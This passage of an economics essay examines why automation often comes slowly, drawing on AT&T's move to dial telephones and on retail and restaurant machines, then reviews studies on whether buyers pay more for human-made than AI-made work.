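In the early twentieth century, telephone operators connected calls by plugging cords into a switchboard. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, had already invented a mechanical switch for this in 1889. AT&T, which came to run most of the US telephone network, installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and replaced its last manual exchange in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) set out to explain why the change took so long in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*.

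By the 1920s, AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and more than half of its staff were telephone operators, so it had plenty of work to automate. It also had ample capital and made its own equipment.

For the first 30 years, automatic telephone switches were not good enough. When AT&T tested them in the early 1900s, it found no real savings and no better service than operators provided. The machines took about another decade to match operators on speed and accuracy. In 1917 the company began advising its local subsidiaries to adopt them in large cities, where its engineers expected to need 70 to 80 percent fewer operators.

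The switch also had to work with the rest of the business. Operators timed calls, wrote the billing tickets and helped callers who had the wrong number. Callers in big cities asked for an exchange by name, which they couldn't dial until AT&T put letters next to the numbers on the dial. Customers needed new telephones, new directories and lessons in dialing.

Feigenbaum and Gross model this as a cost of mixing methods. Suppose switching a call and billing for it together cost 85 cents when people do both. A machine would save 10 cents on each task, but using a machine for one and a person for the other adds 15 cents. Automating only the switching therefore raises the cost to 90 cents. Automating both lowers it to 65 cents, but the company has to pay for two machines and change both departments.

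By 1919 AT&T had solved enough of these problems to begin, and it still took another 59 years to finish. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute most of that time to the size of the remaining exchanges. A network of *Q* telephones has *Q*(*Q* − 1)/2 possible connections, which is more than a billion for 45,000 telephones. They assume that the cost of manual switching grows with the number of possible connections. If a machine saves *s* dollars a year per connection and costs *F* dollars a year, it pays when *s* × *Q*²/2 is greater than *F*. The minimum viable scale is then approximately

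*Q* = √(2*F*/*s*)

Halving the cost of a system halves the number of bakers needed in the bakery formula, but here it lowers the minimum size of the network by only 29 percent, because that size varies with the square root of the cost. The machine's cost has to fall to a hundredth to make it worthwhile in a town a tenth the size.

That assumption is probably too strong, because operators connect only the calls people make, not all the calls they could make. Between 1902 and 1917 the number of US telephones grew fivefold, yet telephone companies' employees per million calls fell from 15.5 to 12.0. These are national figures for all staff, so costs could still have been rising in the big cities, where AT&T's engineers saw the problem. Even if costs grew only in proportion to calls, large exchanges would have automated first.

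Larger cities were more likely to have dial telephone service by 1940. Of the 50 largest cities in the sample, 98 percent had at least some, compared with 79 percent of the next 50, 31 percent of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7 percent of the rest. The last exchange to switch to dial, on California's Santa Catalina Island, served about 2,000 people. Operators' pay seems to have mattered less than city size. AT&T's records mention rising wages, but Feigenbaum and Gross found that cities where more young women already had jobs did not automate sooner.

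AT&T's status as a regulated monopoly probably doesn't explain its delay in automating. Regulators set its prices to give a return on its capital, which rewarded spending on equipment. The state-run telephone services in Britain and Australia were just as slow, taking from 1912 to 1976 and from 1912 to 1991 respectively.

Small exchanges were usually the last to be automated, but some of the first buyers of Strowger's switch were independent companies with small rural exchanges, where it was hard to offer service around the clock. Even if a village made only five calls a night, an operator had to sit at the switchboard all night, so a machine that did a few minutes of work replaced a whole shift.

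### What happened to the operators

*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2020) compares cities before and after they switched to dial telephones. The number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent almost at once. These jobs had provided about 2 percent of that group's employment. Yet young women who came of age later were no less likely to have a job, because secretarial and restaurant work grew. Those jobs paid about the same as operator work or slightly less. The losses were harder to absorb in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression.

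Women who were already operators when their city replaced manual switching were less likely to be working ten years later than similar operators in cities that had kept it. Those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid jobs.

The switch to dial telephones was sudden in each city but slow across the country. In the cities that Feigenbaum and Gross studied, operators made up 55 percent of telephone workers in both 1930 and 1940, although the share of AT&T's telephones with a dial rose from 32 to 60 percent. Callers still needed operators for long-distance calls, information and emergencies.

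Operators had also given the service a human touch, and some customers were upset at having to dial for themselves. That did little to save the jobs, because few customers could switch to another company and nobody offered them the choice of paying extra for an operator.

### Folding laundry and painting nails

Laundroid was a cabinet that took in a pile of clean clothes and folded them. Its Japanese maker, Seven Dreamers, priced it at about $16,000, and the machine took five to ten minutes to fold a T-shirt. The company went bankrupt in 2019.

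Suppose a household takes ten minutes to fold a load of 30 items and values that time at $15 an hour, as in the dishwasher example. Folding by machine then saves $2.50 a load, or $650 a year at five loads a week. At that rate the machine takes about 25 years to pay for itself, ignoring interest and repairs, and few households would keep an appliance that long.

A laundromat could have shared one Laundroid among many households, but at its speed the machine would have folded only 6 to 12 shirts an hour. A person folding at a household pace does that many in two to four minutes.

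FoldiMate, a rival machine, was meant to sell for about $980 and worked much faster, but a person had to clip each garment in place, and it could not fold small items such as socks or large ones such as sheets. If it halved the time a person spent on each load, it would save $325 a year at five loads a week and pay for itself in about three years. At two loads a week, that would take seven and a half years. The company closed before putting the machine on sale, so we don't know whether households would have bought it.

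Nail-painting robots were more likely to get enough use, since one machine in a busy shop can serve many people. In 2022 Target tried robots from the San Francisco company Clockwork that painted a customer's nails in about ten minutes for around $10. A robot in constant use would take in about $60 an hour, but one with a customer every half hour would take in about $20, and the company had to pay for the machine and floor space out of that.

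The robot only applied polish. A manicurist also removes old polish, trims and shapes the nails, and repairs broken ones. A salon that bought a robot would still need someone to do that work, so a salon with only one manicurist on duty would save no wages.

### Walmart's robots and the problem of indivisible jobs

In 2020 Walmart ended its contract with Bossa Nova Robotics, whose robots scanned store shelves for missing products. About 500 stores had them, and Walmart had planned to expand to 1,000, according to Retail Dive. In 2018, Fortune noted that Walmart had not revealed whether the robots were saving it money.

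Shelf scanning seemed easy to automate. Feigenbaum and Gross give it as an example of a simple task that a machine can take over with few other changes. A robot can scan a shelf without anyone redesigning the checkout or the delivery schedule.

Looking for gaps is only part of anyone's job. Employers usually pay for whole shifts, so they cannot stop paying for a few minutes of one. As with the bakers who check ingredients, the minutes a machine saves are worth something only if the firm can cut paid hours or find other work to fill them.

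Suppose a shop has 46 hours of work a day and needs six eight-hour shifts to cover it. A machine that takes over two hours of work leaves 44, which still takes six shifts, so the shop saves nothing. In a shop with 41 hours of work, the same machine cuts the shifts from six to five and saves eight hours of pay.

These differences average out across a large chain. If workloads are spread evenly, one store in four will drop an eight-hour shift, an average saving of two hours per store. Scheduling in whole shifts can therefore protect a worker in a single small shop, but it should not have kept a company with 500 robots from saving labor hours.

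The bigger obstacle for Walmart was that it already had people in the aisles. *Walmart Unplugs Its Fleet of Shelf-Scanning Robots* (Das, 2020) lists the reported reasons for dropping the robots. More customers were ordering for pickup and delivery, so more workers were walking the aisles to collect items, and they could see what was missing. Walmart had also found other, often simpler methods that worked just as well, and the head of its US business had suggested that customers might react badly to the robots.

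A robot that finds gaps on shelves can be worth much less to a store whose workers are already in the aisles. Suppose a store pays someone $20 an hour, benefits included, to look for gaps two hours a day. That costs $14,600 a year, so a robot that did the whole task would be worth up to that much annually. Now suppose workers who are already collecting orders report the gaps they see. If they make 300 reports a day at five seconds each, the task takes 25 minutes a day and costs about $3,000 a year. The robot is then worth about 80 percent less, though its price and the hourly wage haven't changed.

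A robot could still pay for itself by finding empty shelf space that workers miss, since those gaps lose sales. Walmart's view that simpler methods worked as well suggests that this extra benefit was small. Fierce Electronics' *Walmart fires store robots, but Bossa Nova remains bullish* reports that Bossa Nova's founder, Sarjoun Skaff, stood by the technology and said its software worked equally well with fixed cameras.

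### Counting milk at Starbucks

In September 2025, Starbucks gave more than 11,000 North American stores an app that counted milk and syrups through a tablet's camera. Its developer, NomadGo, said counts could be up to eight times faster than by hand (Stone, 2026, *Why Starbucks Was Right to Pull the Plug*). Starbucks retired the app after nine months.

Company sources cited in *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment* (Rogelberg, 2026) said the app often miscounted or mislabeled items. A shift supervisor in Washington State told Rogelberg that staff also had to rearrange their storage to suit the app, and that wrong counts led to wrong deliveries. "It started off not particularly accurate and got less accurate over time," the supervisor said. Starbucks sent Rogelberg comments from other baristas who thought the app had improved the process.

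Starbucks's AI inventory app saved no time when staff had to repeat its counts by hand. Even accurate counts would have saved only a limited amount. In the memo retiring the app, quoted in The Next Web's *Starbucks pulls its AI inventory tool nine months in*, Starbucks told staff to count milk and drink ingredients the same way as other stock. So baristas had already been counting the other stock by hand, and someone had to be in the storeroom with or without the app.

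### Restaurant robots

Robots that carry food to tables have the same difficulty as Walmart's, and they also have to fit in with the rest of the restaurant. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that a server takes orders, clears tables and brings the bill, in time with the kitchen and the customers. A robot that only carries plates leaves those other tasks to someone else. Chili's, which had put robots in dozens of its restaurants, stopped expanding the program in 2022.

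A robot that carries plates may lose a restaurant money even if it costs much less per hour than a server. Suppose a café with one server rents a robot for $1,000 a month and is open 300 hours a month, so the robot costs $3.33 an hour. The server earns $15 an hour and spends a quarter of the time carrying plates, which comes to $3.75 an hour in wages. The robot saves none of those wages, because someone still has to take the orders. The café would be $1,000 a month worse off unless the server could handle more tables and there were customers to fill them.

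With three robots, a restaurant could cut its servers on duty from eight to six. That would save $30 an hour in wages, while the robots would rent for a total of $10 an hour. Busy restaurants therefore have a reason to automate part of a server's job long before small ones do, even when both pay the same for a robot.

### Starbucks and its baristas

Imas describes Starbucks as rolling back automation, but the company's own account is narrower. In Starbucks' *Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Niccol said that over the previous couple of years the company had been removing labor from its stores in the hope that equipment would make up for it, and that this assumption had turned out to be wrong.

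Starbucks paused the rollout of its expensive Siren equipment for cold drinks and food, and gave up on a new cold-brew machine. It kept installing a new coffee brewer, which 70 percent of its US company-run stores already had, and expanded the use of software that decides which drinks baristas make first. Niccol did not rule out using Siren in future; according to CBS News, he said only that Starbucks did not need it in all 10,000 stores.

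Starbucks's case for hiring was largely about speed. The company said spending on labor did more than spending on equipment to serve customers quickly and increase sales. When it tested new staffing arrangements in 700 stores, service became faster and the number of purchases grew. In stores that tested the ordering software, the average wait in the café fell by two minutes.

Starbucks also said the staffing test improved "connection" with customers. But a store with more baristas is likely to be both faster and friendlier, so the test can't show whether customers were responding to the speed or the friendliness. Starbucks could find out by giving some stores extra staff who only make drinks and other stores extra staff who only serve at the counter.

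Hiring was expensive at first. Starbucks's operating margin fell 4.5 percentage points in a year, to 8.2 percent in the quarter that ended in March 2025, partly because of the extra labor. Grams (2026), the chief operating officer, wrote in *Starbucks investments in coffeehouse partners are paying off* that the company had invested more than $500 million in its store staff by April 2026. Grams values pay and benefits at more than $30 an hour for baristas who average at least 20 hours a week.

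At $30 an hour, $500 million buys about 16.7 million hours. Spread over 10,000 stores and the 19 months since the plan began, that is roughly 20 hours a week per store, or half a full-time job. The true figure may be lower because some of the money went to things like scheduling and management. Some baristas thought this was not enough, and more than 1,000 union members went on strike in November 2025 to demand more staff (Fortune, 2026).

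Starbucks' sales have recovered since. In the quarter that ended in September 2026, US sales at comparable stores were 7.7 percent higher than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Starbucks Q4 revenue falls 4.5 pct, net income surges 408.8 pct* (2026). Worldwide, comparable sales rose 7.2 percent. The number of purchases rose 1.8 percent and the average amount spent rose 5.2 percent, so most of the growth came from customers spending more each time. *4 operations moves behind Starbucks' 2027 growth plan* (Cansler, 2026) reports that the chief financial officer attributed the higher spending to prices, extra items, the mix of products and delivery.

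Starbucks had also cut its menu by 30 percent, brought back comfortable seats and closed hundreds of stores, and the closures may have sent customers to the remaining ones. The results are consistent with the extra baristas paying for themselves, but they don't show how much of the growth came from hiring.

Starbucks is still buying machines. In the 2027 fiscal year, it plans to test AI that helps baristas enter drive-through orders while they talk to customers, Cansler reports. It will also test a new espresso machine, the Mastrena 3, which cuts the time to pull shots from 70 seconds to 35, according to KSAT's *Starbucks sees room to expand with hundreds of new US stores* (2026).

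Those 35 seconds are worth about 29 cents at $30 an hour. But a barista can steam milk or take the next cup while the coffee pours, so the machine may save almost no labor. It is most useful in the morning rush, when the same staff could serve more people before the queue puts customers off. At a quiet store in mid-afternoon, it may be worth nothing.

### What cheaper machines would change

Several of these cases have more than one cause.

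| Why people kept the work | Cases | Would a cheaper machine change this? |
|---|---|---|
| Too little work | Small telephone exchanges, folding laundry at home | Yes, but slowly |
| Poor performance | Telephone switches before 1917, Laundroid, Starbucks's counting app | Only if the machine also gets better |
| Indivisible jobs | Shelf scanning, serving food, painting nails in a small salon | Not until machines do enough to cut a shift |
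| Customers wanting people | Possibly part of Starbucks's hiring | No, unless the price gap becomes too large |

Where a job stays human because there is too little work to justify a machine, falling costs can eventually make automation worthwhile even in the smallest places, as happened with telephone exchanges and, in a different way, with elevator operators. Many towns got dial service both because the equipment had improved and because the towns had grown.

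Lower prices do little about poor performance. If a free app miscounts the milk, staff still have to count it again, and the store loses sales when the wrong delivery arrives. However, if a developer can make a system more accurate by spending more on computing, cheaper computing will also improve performance.

A job whose tasks can't be split up can survive even when the machines are free. If a robot carries the plates in a one-server café and a tablet takes the orders, the owner still needs someone to clear the tables and deal with complaints. Each new machine makes the server's work easier but doesn't reduce the wage bill. The job ends when the owner can give the few remaining tasks to the cook, which may happen well before machines can do every task.

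None of these cases clearly shows that customers will pay for human service. Walmart was concerned about how shoppers would react to the robots, but a shopper who dislikes a two-meter machine in the aisle may not mind a camera on the ceiling. Starbucks improved its speed, seating and staffing together, so the effect of staffing is hard to separate from the others. Experiments in which people choose between a human and a machine providing the same service would test this better.

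## Why buyers pay more for work done by a person

In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the American economist Thorstein Veblen compared a hand-wrought silver spoon costing ten to twenty dollars with a machine-made spoon of a cheap metal, such as aluminum, costing ten to twenty cents. The silver spoon was no better to eat with, but its owner might find it more beautiful. Veblen then imagined the owner learning that it was a machine-made imitation, good enough to fool anyone but an expert who looked closely. He thought the owner would value it 80 or 90 percent less, even as something to look at.

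In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), Thorstein Veblen guessed, without data, that a hand-wrought silver spoon would lose 80 or 90 percent of its value to its owner if it turned out to be an imitation. He concluded that people often mistake expense for beauty. The discovery would change only the owner's belief about who made the spoon, and researchers now test the demand for human work in much the same way.

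### Measuring the premium

The handmade premium is the extra amount a buyer pays for an otherwise identical good because a person made it. If someone would pay $15 for Veblen's spoon when they believe a silversmith made it, and $3 when they believe a machine did, the premium is $12.

Shop prices are a poor guide to how much extra buyers will pay because a person made something. A hand-thrown bowl that costs $10 more than a factory bowl may also have a better glaze, and its buyer might have paid just as much if a machine had made it. So researchers have to control for differences in the goods. They can show everyone the same object and tell some people that a person made it and others that a machine did, which means giving some of them false information. Or they can find human and machine works that people can't tell apart and label them truthfully.

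The second method takes a lot of preparation. *Valuing AI Art* (2026), by Lane, Pickard, Walker and Heinrich, describes it in a plan for auctions of art prints and of mugs with haiku on them. For the prints, they gather images from art students, a library and a museum, and generate others with AI. They show people 50 images at a time and ask how likely it is that a person made each one. They keep an image only if the average answer is statistically indistinguishable from 50 percent. They then ask other people what they would pay for a print of each image, without saying who made it, and match human and AI images with about the same value.

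An inexpensive way to study what people would pay is to ask them. In the survey for *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI-generated work. But respondents didn't have to spend any money to say this, and the percentage includes both people who would pay a cent more and people who would pay double.

Real-money bids are better evidence if the rules make it best for people to bid what the good is worth to them. In one common procedure, each person writes down a bid, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. Anyone who bid at least that much buys the good at the drawn price. Suppose a print is worth $8 to someone. If they bid $12 and the price is $10, they pay $10 for an $8 print. If they bid $5 and the price is $6, they miss a print they would have been glad to buy. A bid of $8 avoids both mistakes. Bidding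 what the good is worth to you is also best in an auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, the kind that Lane and the others planned.

### Gifts, tattoos and eyeglass frames

In four studies, Fuchs, Schreier and van Osselaer (*The Handmade Effect*, 2015) found that people were more attracted to a product when the seller described it as handmade instead of machine-made, largely because they felt that handmade things symbolically "contain love".

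Fuchs and colleagues found that the purpose of the purchase mattered a great deal. People were keener to buy the handmade version as a gift for someone they loved, but not for a more distant acquaintance. They also paid more for handmade gifts when they wanted to convey love than when they wanted the best-performing product. According to *Consumers value handmade products* (2015), a release from the American Marketing Association, buyers did not need to know who the maker was. Later work by other researchers, described in SheThePeople's *Does 'Made With Love' Really Sell?*, suggests that some shoppers see love in a handmade label and others don't care about it, depending on how they shop.

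People also care who makes things they buy for themselves, so love can't be the only reason they pay more for human work. In *Preference for human (vs. robotic) labor is stronger in symbolic consumption contexts*, Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2021) proposed that buyers want human work when a product expresses who they are. They tested this in four experiments, each comparing an expressive purchase with a similar one that was merely useful.

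In the first experiment, students imagined getting a tattoo or having one removed, and chose between a person and a robot supervised by a person. The researchers told them the results would be identical. In the second, people imagined being a doctor who wanted a printed poster of a skull, either to decorate the office or to explain anatomy to patients. They saw two posters, one supposedly designed by a person and the other by an algorithm. The third experiment repeated this with a human painter and a drawing robot. In the last, people had found eyeglass frames or lenses that suited them and chose whether a person or a robot should make them, at the same price.

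The experiments used different scales, so the table converts the average answers to a single scale. A score of 0 means people were indifferent, and 100 means everyone preferred the person as strongly as the scale allowed.

| Choice | Participants | Expressive purchase | Useful purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting or removing a tattoo | 144 | 61 | 21 |
| Poster design, to decorate or to explain | 322 | 35 | 18 |
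| Poster drawing, to decorate or to explain | 402 | 39 | 17 |
| Eyeglass frames or lenses | 201 | 39 | 8 |

In the poster experiments, buyers' preference for a person was about twice as strong for the expressive purchase as for the less expressive one. It was three times as strong in the tattoo comparison and five times as strong in the glasses comparison, where the preference for lenses was too weak to distinguish from indifference.

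The poster experiments show why the same object has to be tested under both labels. Averaged over both labelings, people slightly preferred the poster on the left, perhaps because they liked that picture more. If it had always carried the human label, the researchers would have mistaken part of that liking for a preference for work done by a person. They swapped the labels for half of the participants, so the appeal of the picture cancels out.

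These numbers measure how strongly people preferred one frame to the other, but nobody bought anything. Someone who prefers the human-made frame at an equal price might choose the robot-made one if it cost $5 less.

The second experiment also can't show whether people were favoring the person or avoiding the machine. Granulo and colleagues inferred that people dislike machine design for expressive products, because the algorithm's poster scored much lower for decorating than for teaching, while the human's scored about the same for both. But every participant saw one poster by a human and one by an algorithm, and a low score for the algorithm's poster on the right was also a high score for the human's poster on the left.

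Yunhao Zhang and Renée Gosline ran a better test in *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*. They collected advertising copy and campaign messages from human experts, from ChatGPT and from the two working together, and told only some readers who had made each piece. According to MIT Sloan's summary, readers who knew the source favored the human work but did not mark down the AI's. If that holds for products, a potter gains by telling customers that a person made the bowl, and a factory loses nothing by keeping quiet about its machines.

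### Wanting what others cannot have

A handmade good is usually scarce, since a person can only make so many, and some buyers may be paying for the scarcity. Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, argue that people enjoy owning something more when others want it and can't have it. In simplified form, they write the value of a good to its owner as

value = own taste + *α* × (largest unmet desire beyond the owner's own)

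where *α* measures how much the owner cares about being the one who has it. Suppose a print is worth $4 to a buyer, the keenest person left without one would have valued it at $7, and *α* is 0.5. The buyer then values the print at $4 + 0.5 × $3, or $5.50. If everyone left out values it at less than $4, the second term is zero.

In the first experiment, 118 people bid real money for a T-shirt designed for the laboratory, using the random-price procedure. In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a die to choose a few people who couldn't bid. The median bid was $2.50 when everyone could bid and $5 when some people were barred. There were enough shirts for everybody, so the bidders weren't competing.

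A second experiment, with 274 people, used an auction for a single shirt. Barring people at random raised the average bid by 78 cents, even though it reduced competition. With four potential bidders, simulated revenue rose from $1.70 to $4.04 when one of them could not take part. When the experimenters barred the people who wanted the shirt least, revenue stayed much closer to its level with everyone included, as the formula predicts, because the people left out did not want the shirt more than the winner did.

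In the other two experiments, people who were anonymous to each other bid online for prints of a painting by one of the researchers. One experiment had 446 bidders, some of whom knew that the others in their group wanted the print at least as much as they did. These bidders offered 68 cents more, on a base of $3.67, when three others might lose the chance to buy instead of one. Bidders who knew that the others wanted it less did not raise their bids. In the last experiment, the median bid of 100 people rose from $4 to $6 if 40 percent of them would be shut out at random. Imas describes this in his essay as nearly doubling, but it is a 50 percent increase.

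None of these experiments varied who made the good. They show that exclusion raises bids, and a seller of machine-made goods can exclude people too. Imas and Madarász mention the streetwear brand Supreme, which sells fairly standard clothing in small quantities at a large markup. If exclusivity were all that buyers wanted from handmade goods, factories could supply it by making fewer goods.

Imas's forecast of growing demand for human work therefore depends on there being a reason why machine-made work can't be exclusive in the same way, and a later experiment with Graelin Mandel provides one. People bid for physical art prints described as made with more or less AI, and as either the only copy or one of many. According to Imas, being the only copy raised the value of human-made work by 44 percent and AI-generated work by 21 percent.

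If both prints would sell for $10 as one of many copies, the only copy would sell for $14.40 if a person made it and $12.10 if AI did. Exclusivity would then make the human-made print $2.30, or 19 percent, more expensive than the AI print. The real premium would be larger if bidders already valued the AI print less, but Imas reports only the percentage increases of 44 and 21 percent. He also doesn't report the number of bidders, so it is hard to judge how reliable the difference is.

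Imas's explanation is that people think of AI work as reproducible, however many copies the seller says there are. This is a little odd, because anyone with a scanner can also reprint a human painting. Perhaps bidders trusted artists to keep a promise not to print more, because breaking it would hurt their reputation. A company selling AI images might narrow the gap by earning the same trust, for instance by registering each print.

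### Separating the causes

Researchers have proposed at least five reasons for the premium: the love buyers see in a handmade thing, the effort behind it, its uniqueness, contact with its maker, and status. All of them predict that people will pay more for human work, so to tell them apart we need evidence from cases where their predictions differ.

Contact with the maker's hands is the easiest explanation to test, and the premium doesn't require it. In Granulo and colleagues' second experiment, buyers cared who designed a poster even though a machine printed it. Touch may add something in other cases.

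Love explains why the premium on gifts appeared for close relations and not for distant ones, but it explains much less about eyeglasses. Granulo and colleagues asked buyers how unique and how "full of love" they wanted the frames or lenses to be, then estimated how much of the stronger preference for human-made frames went along with each answer. Uniqueness accounted for 0.22 points on the six-point scale and love for 0.01. Product quality, the importance of the part, and beliefs about how factories normally make it also accounted for little.

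But uniqueness accounts for just over a quarter of the 0.78-point difference between frames and lenses. Much of the rest could be precision, which the researchers did not measure, because buyers may think a robot grinds a better lens. The estimate also depends on what people reported wanting, which the researchers could not vary by experiment. The experiment with the human painter and the drawing robot gives the uniqueness explanation some independent support, because the expressive purpose strengthened the preference for a human painter only among people who generally like to own unusual things.

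Whether uniqueness protects human work depends on whether machines can offer it too. Puntoni, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton in *What Jobs Will AI Replace?* that people are likely to keep seeing uniqueness as a human advantage, and that the effect may even get stronger as machines do more. He may be right about factory robots, which are built to make identical copies, but an image generator can make a different picture for every customer. Granulo and colleagues left it to later research whether people would accept machine work more readily if it were unique. Imas and Mandel's experiment with prints comes closest to answering this. An AI-made print did gain value when it was the only copy, but only about half as much as a human-made one.

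The evidence on effort is weaker. *Struggle Premium* attributes its survey result to effort, but respondents could have been thinking of any of the other reasons. A proper test would compare human-made work that took different numbers of hours. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) lists effort alongside a connection to the maker and the sense that a mind with experiences is behind the work. Studies of art that Columbia Business School describes in *Why AI Art Leaves Us Unimpressed* give some support to the last of these. Viewers who thought AI had made a picture of people in hardship, such as disaster survivors, felt less empathy for them and in some cases were less likely to donate money afterward.

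Status can mean showing off to others or the private satisfaction of having what they lack. Showing off requires an audience, but Imas and Madarász's online bidders had none and still paid more when others missed out. Imas and Madarász also give the example of a diamond buyer, who could wear a good fake and save the difference in price if the only aim were to impress people. Similarly, dinner guests would never notice Veblen's imitation spoon, so if its owner enjoys it less anyway, the loss is private. The exclusion experiments support the private satisfaction explanation, but they don't measure how much of the price of a handmade bowl it explains.

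Machine help also weakens some causes of the premium more than others. A potter who buys an AI-designed pattern still puts in effort and touches every bowl. In *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, people valued art less if it carried an AI label, even where the AI had only assisted a human artist. They gave the artist more credit if they had first seen work that AI had made alone. In a pretest with 28 images, people generally couldn't tell the human works from the AI ones even when they felt sure they could, according to Columbia Business School. So partial automation can cost an artist part of the premium even when buyers cannot see any difference in the work.

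### Lower ratings, same payments

Most studies of AI labels ask people to rate work, and the ratings usually fall when the work is labeled as AI-made. *Beauty Is Human* lists such results for paintings, music and news headlines. Sellers care more about whether people also pay less for work with that label.

In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) asked GPT-4 to write a story in the style of the American author Jason Brown, about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. All 654 participants read the same text. Half believed that Brown had written it, and the researchers told the other half that ChatGPT had. The story stopped in the middle, and readers bid for the ending, offering part of a 50-cent bonus and up to six minutes of tedious transcription work. A random draw decided which offer counted and at what price.

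Readers in the AI group rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, a modest but clear difference, and found it less authentic in particular. Yet their average bid, about 18 cents, was within 0.2 cents of the other group's. They also offered almost the same amount of work and spent only about 2 percent less time reading.

Afterward, 36.6 percent of readers said they would have paid more for a human author. Of these readers, 81 percent said that human writing is more meaningful, and 64 percent said they care about writers' livelihoods. They rated the AI-labeled story half a standard deviation lower, but the label did not significantly change their bids. This mismatch between what they said and what they bid is a good reason to doubt surveys like the one in *Struggle Premium*.

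Abel and Johnson's experiment is less damaging to the premium than it looks, partly because it excludes a large premium but could have missed a small one. Readers who rated the story one standard deviation higher bid 4.8 cents more, so a rating 0.28 standard deviations lower should reduce the bid by about 1.3 cents. The experiment could rule out only effects larger than 0.18 standard deviations of the bids, and a fall of 1.3 cents is probably smaller than that.

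Second, the readers bid when they were halfway through the story. Someone who wants to know what the professor does will want to know regardless of who wrote it, and the label might matter more to a person deciding whether to start. Abel and Johnson mention this limit, but point out that the label barely changed reading time, which was measured from the beginning of the story.

Third, the ending of a story is a poor test of whether buyers pay more for love, uniqueness or status. People don't give story endings as gifts or hang them on a wall, and an ending is worth no less to a reader if a thousand other people read it. Buyers also chose in private, so they couldn't use their choices to show others that they supported human writers.

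Auctions of art prints avoid the last two problems, though the bidding is still private. Lane, Pickard and Walker registered one such auction as *Valuing AI Art* (2024). Their 2025 working paper, *No Silver Lining*, reported that consumers were indifferent between human and AI production, although Granulo and colleagues would expect buyers to pay more for human work when the purchase is expressive, as a print is.

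In July 2026, joined by Timo Heinrich, they published *A Silver Lining?*, a working paper announced by Hamburg University of Technology, on preferences over human-made and AI-generated production in two domains. The new title is a question, which suggests they no longer regard indifference as settled. In June they had planned a larger experiment with 1,068 people from the general population, according to a public registry (Heinrich et al., 2026). Each participant gets £12 to bid on prints or haiku mugs and learns whether the items are the work of people or of AI. The researchers predicted lower bids for AI work in both cases. Judging by the spread of bids in the first experiment, the new one is large enough to detect a difference of about 58 pence. A premium of 20 pence on a mug could matter to a potter with thin margins, but the experiment would probably not detect it.

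When researchers hide the source, people often prefer the machine's work. Abel and Johnson's review reports this for visual art, and ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026) describes the same pattern among music listeners. In Zhang and Gosline's experiment, text by ChatGPT alone earned the highest average satisfaction, closely followed by text from people and AI together, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2023).

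Hidden-source tests measure how large the handmade premium must be to make up for any preference for the AI work. They don't measure the premium itself, because the works differ. Suppose a listener who doesn't know the source would pay $1.20 for an AI song and $1.00 for a human one, and that a human label adds 30 cents. With the labels on, the human song is worth $1.30 to the listener, who chooses it if the prices are equal. If the AI song is free and the human one costs 50 cents, the listener is better off by 40 cents with the AI song and still chooses it despite the label.

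### What sold on CGTrader

Market data have the advantage that buyers are spending their own money on things they need. CGTrader is an online marketplace with more than two million 3D models, which architects, video producers and game designers use in their own work. It began accepting AI-generated models in 2025. *‘Buyers aren’t yet opening their wallets’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports the company's figures for June 2025 to May 2026. One in six of the uploaded models was AI-generated, but these models made up only 2.6 percent of sales and $1 of every $90 in revenue.

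AI models brought in less revenue because they sold less often and earned only about 42 percent as much per sale as other models. The difference in how often they sold may be smaller than it looks. If AI models were a sixth of everything on the site, they sold on average only about 13 percent as often as human-made ones. But if the one in six refers to new uploads, AI's share of the whole catalog would be far lower. For example, if the site had 300,000 uploads in the year, 50,000 would be AI-generated. That is 2.5 percent of two million models, almost exactly AI's share of sales.

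Even so, AI models did badly for their price, and the more likely reason is quality. Five percent of CGTrader's customers had tried an AI model and found that it worked well, while 20 percent had found one inadequate. The chief executive, Dalia Lasaite, told Rogelberg that buyers want very high quality and so tend to prefer human-created models, "at least at this point". A cheap model can become expensive if it needs repair. If a designer earning $30 an hour needs two hours to fix a $5 model, the total cost is $65, which is more than a $40 model that works immediately.

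The purpose of the purchase also suggests a weak preference for a human maker, going by the results for lenses and anatomy posters. A game designer who buys a chair model for the background of a scene isn't expressing anything by it, and the players will never learn who modeled it. Some buyers may want to support human modelers, but customers who felt strongly about that wouldn't have tried the AI models at all.

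AI became good at making images earlier than 3D models. Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, describes research by Samuel Goldberg of Stanford and a colleague on a popular image platform, where the arrival of AI images raised total sales and displaced human creators. A general taste for human work therefore probably doesn't explain why AI-made 3D models failed on CGTrader, since it should have protected illustrators too.

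The evidence from smartphone apps is harder to interpret. Dennis Zhang of Washington University in St. Louis estimated that coding agents had increased app launches by about 160 percent by April 2026, compared with two years earlier, and found that fewer apps were reaching ten reviews. He told Rogelberg that some users may be looking for products with a human touch, or that inexperienced developers may be making worse apps. It is also possible that more apps are competing for the same number of users. Most users have no way of knowing who wrote an app's code, and even if none of them cared, each app would then get fewer reviews.

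CGTrader could test more directly than these comparisons do whether buyers' taste or the models' quality is holding back sales of AI models. It could hide the AI label from a random half of its customers for a month, with their consent, and let them return any model that didn't work. If taste was the cause, AI models would sell better to the customers who couldn't see the label. If quality was the cause, they would sell about as badly to both groups and be returned more often.

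## Craft industries that survived the machine

Experiments with prints and eyeglass frames test what people prefer in a single purchase. To keep a craft worker employed, buyers have to keep paying extra throughout the worker's career. Watchmaking and weaving are good tests of whether they do, because machines have made cheaper substitutes in both industries for decades.

### The price problem William Morris met

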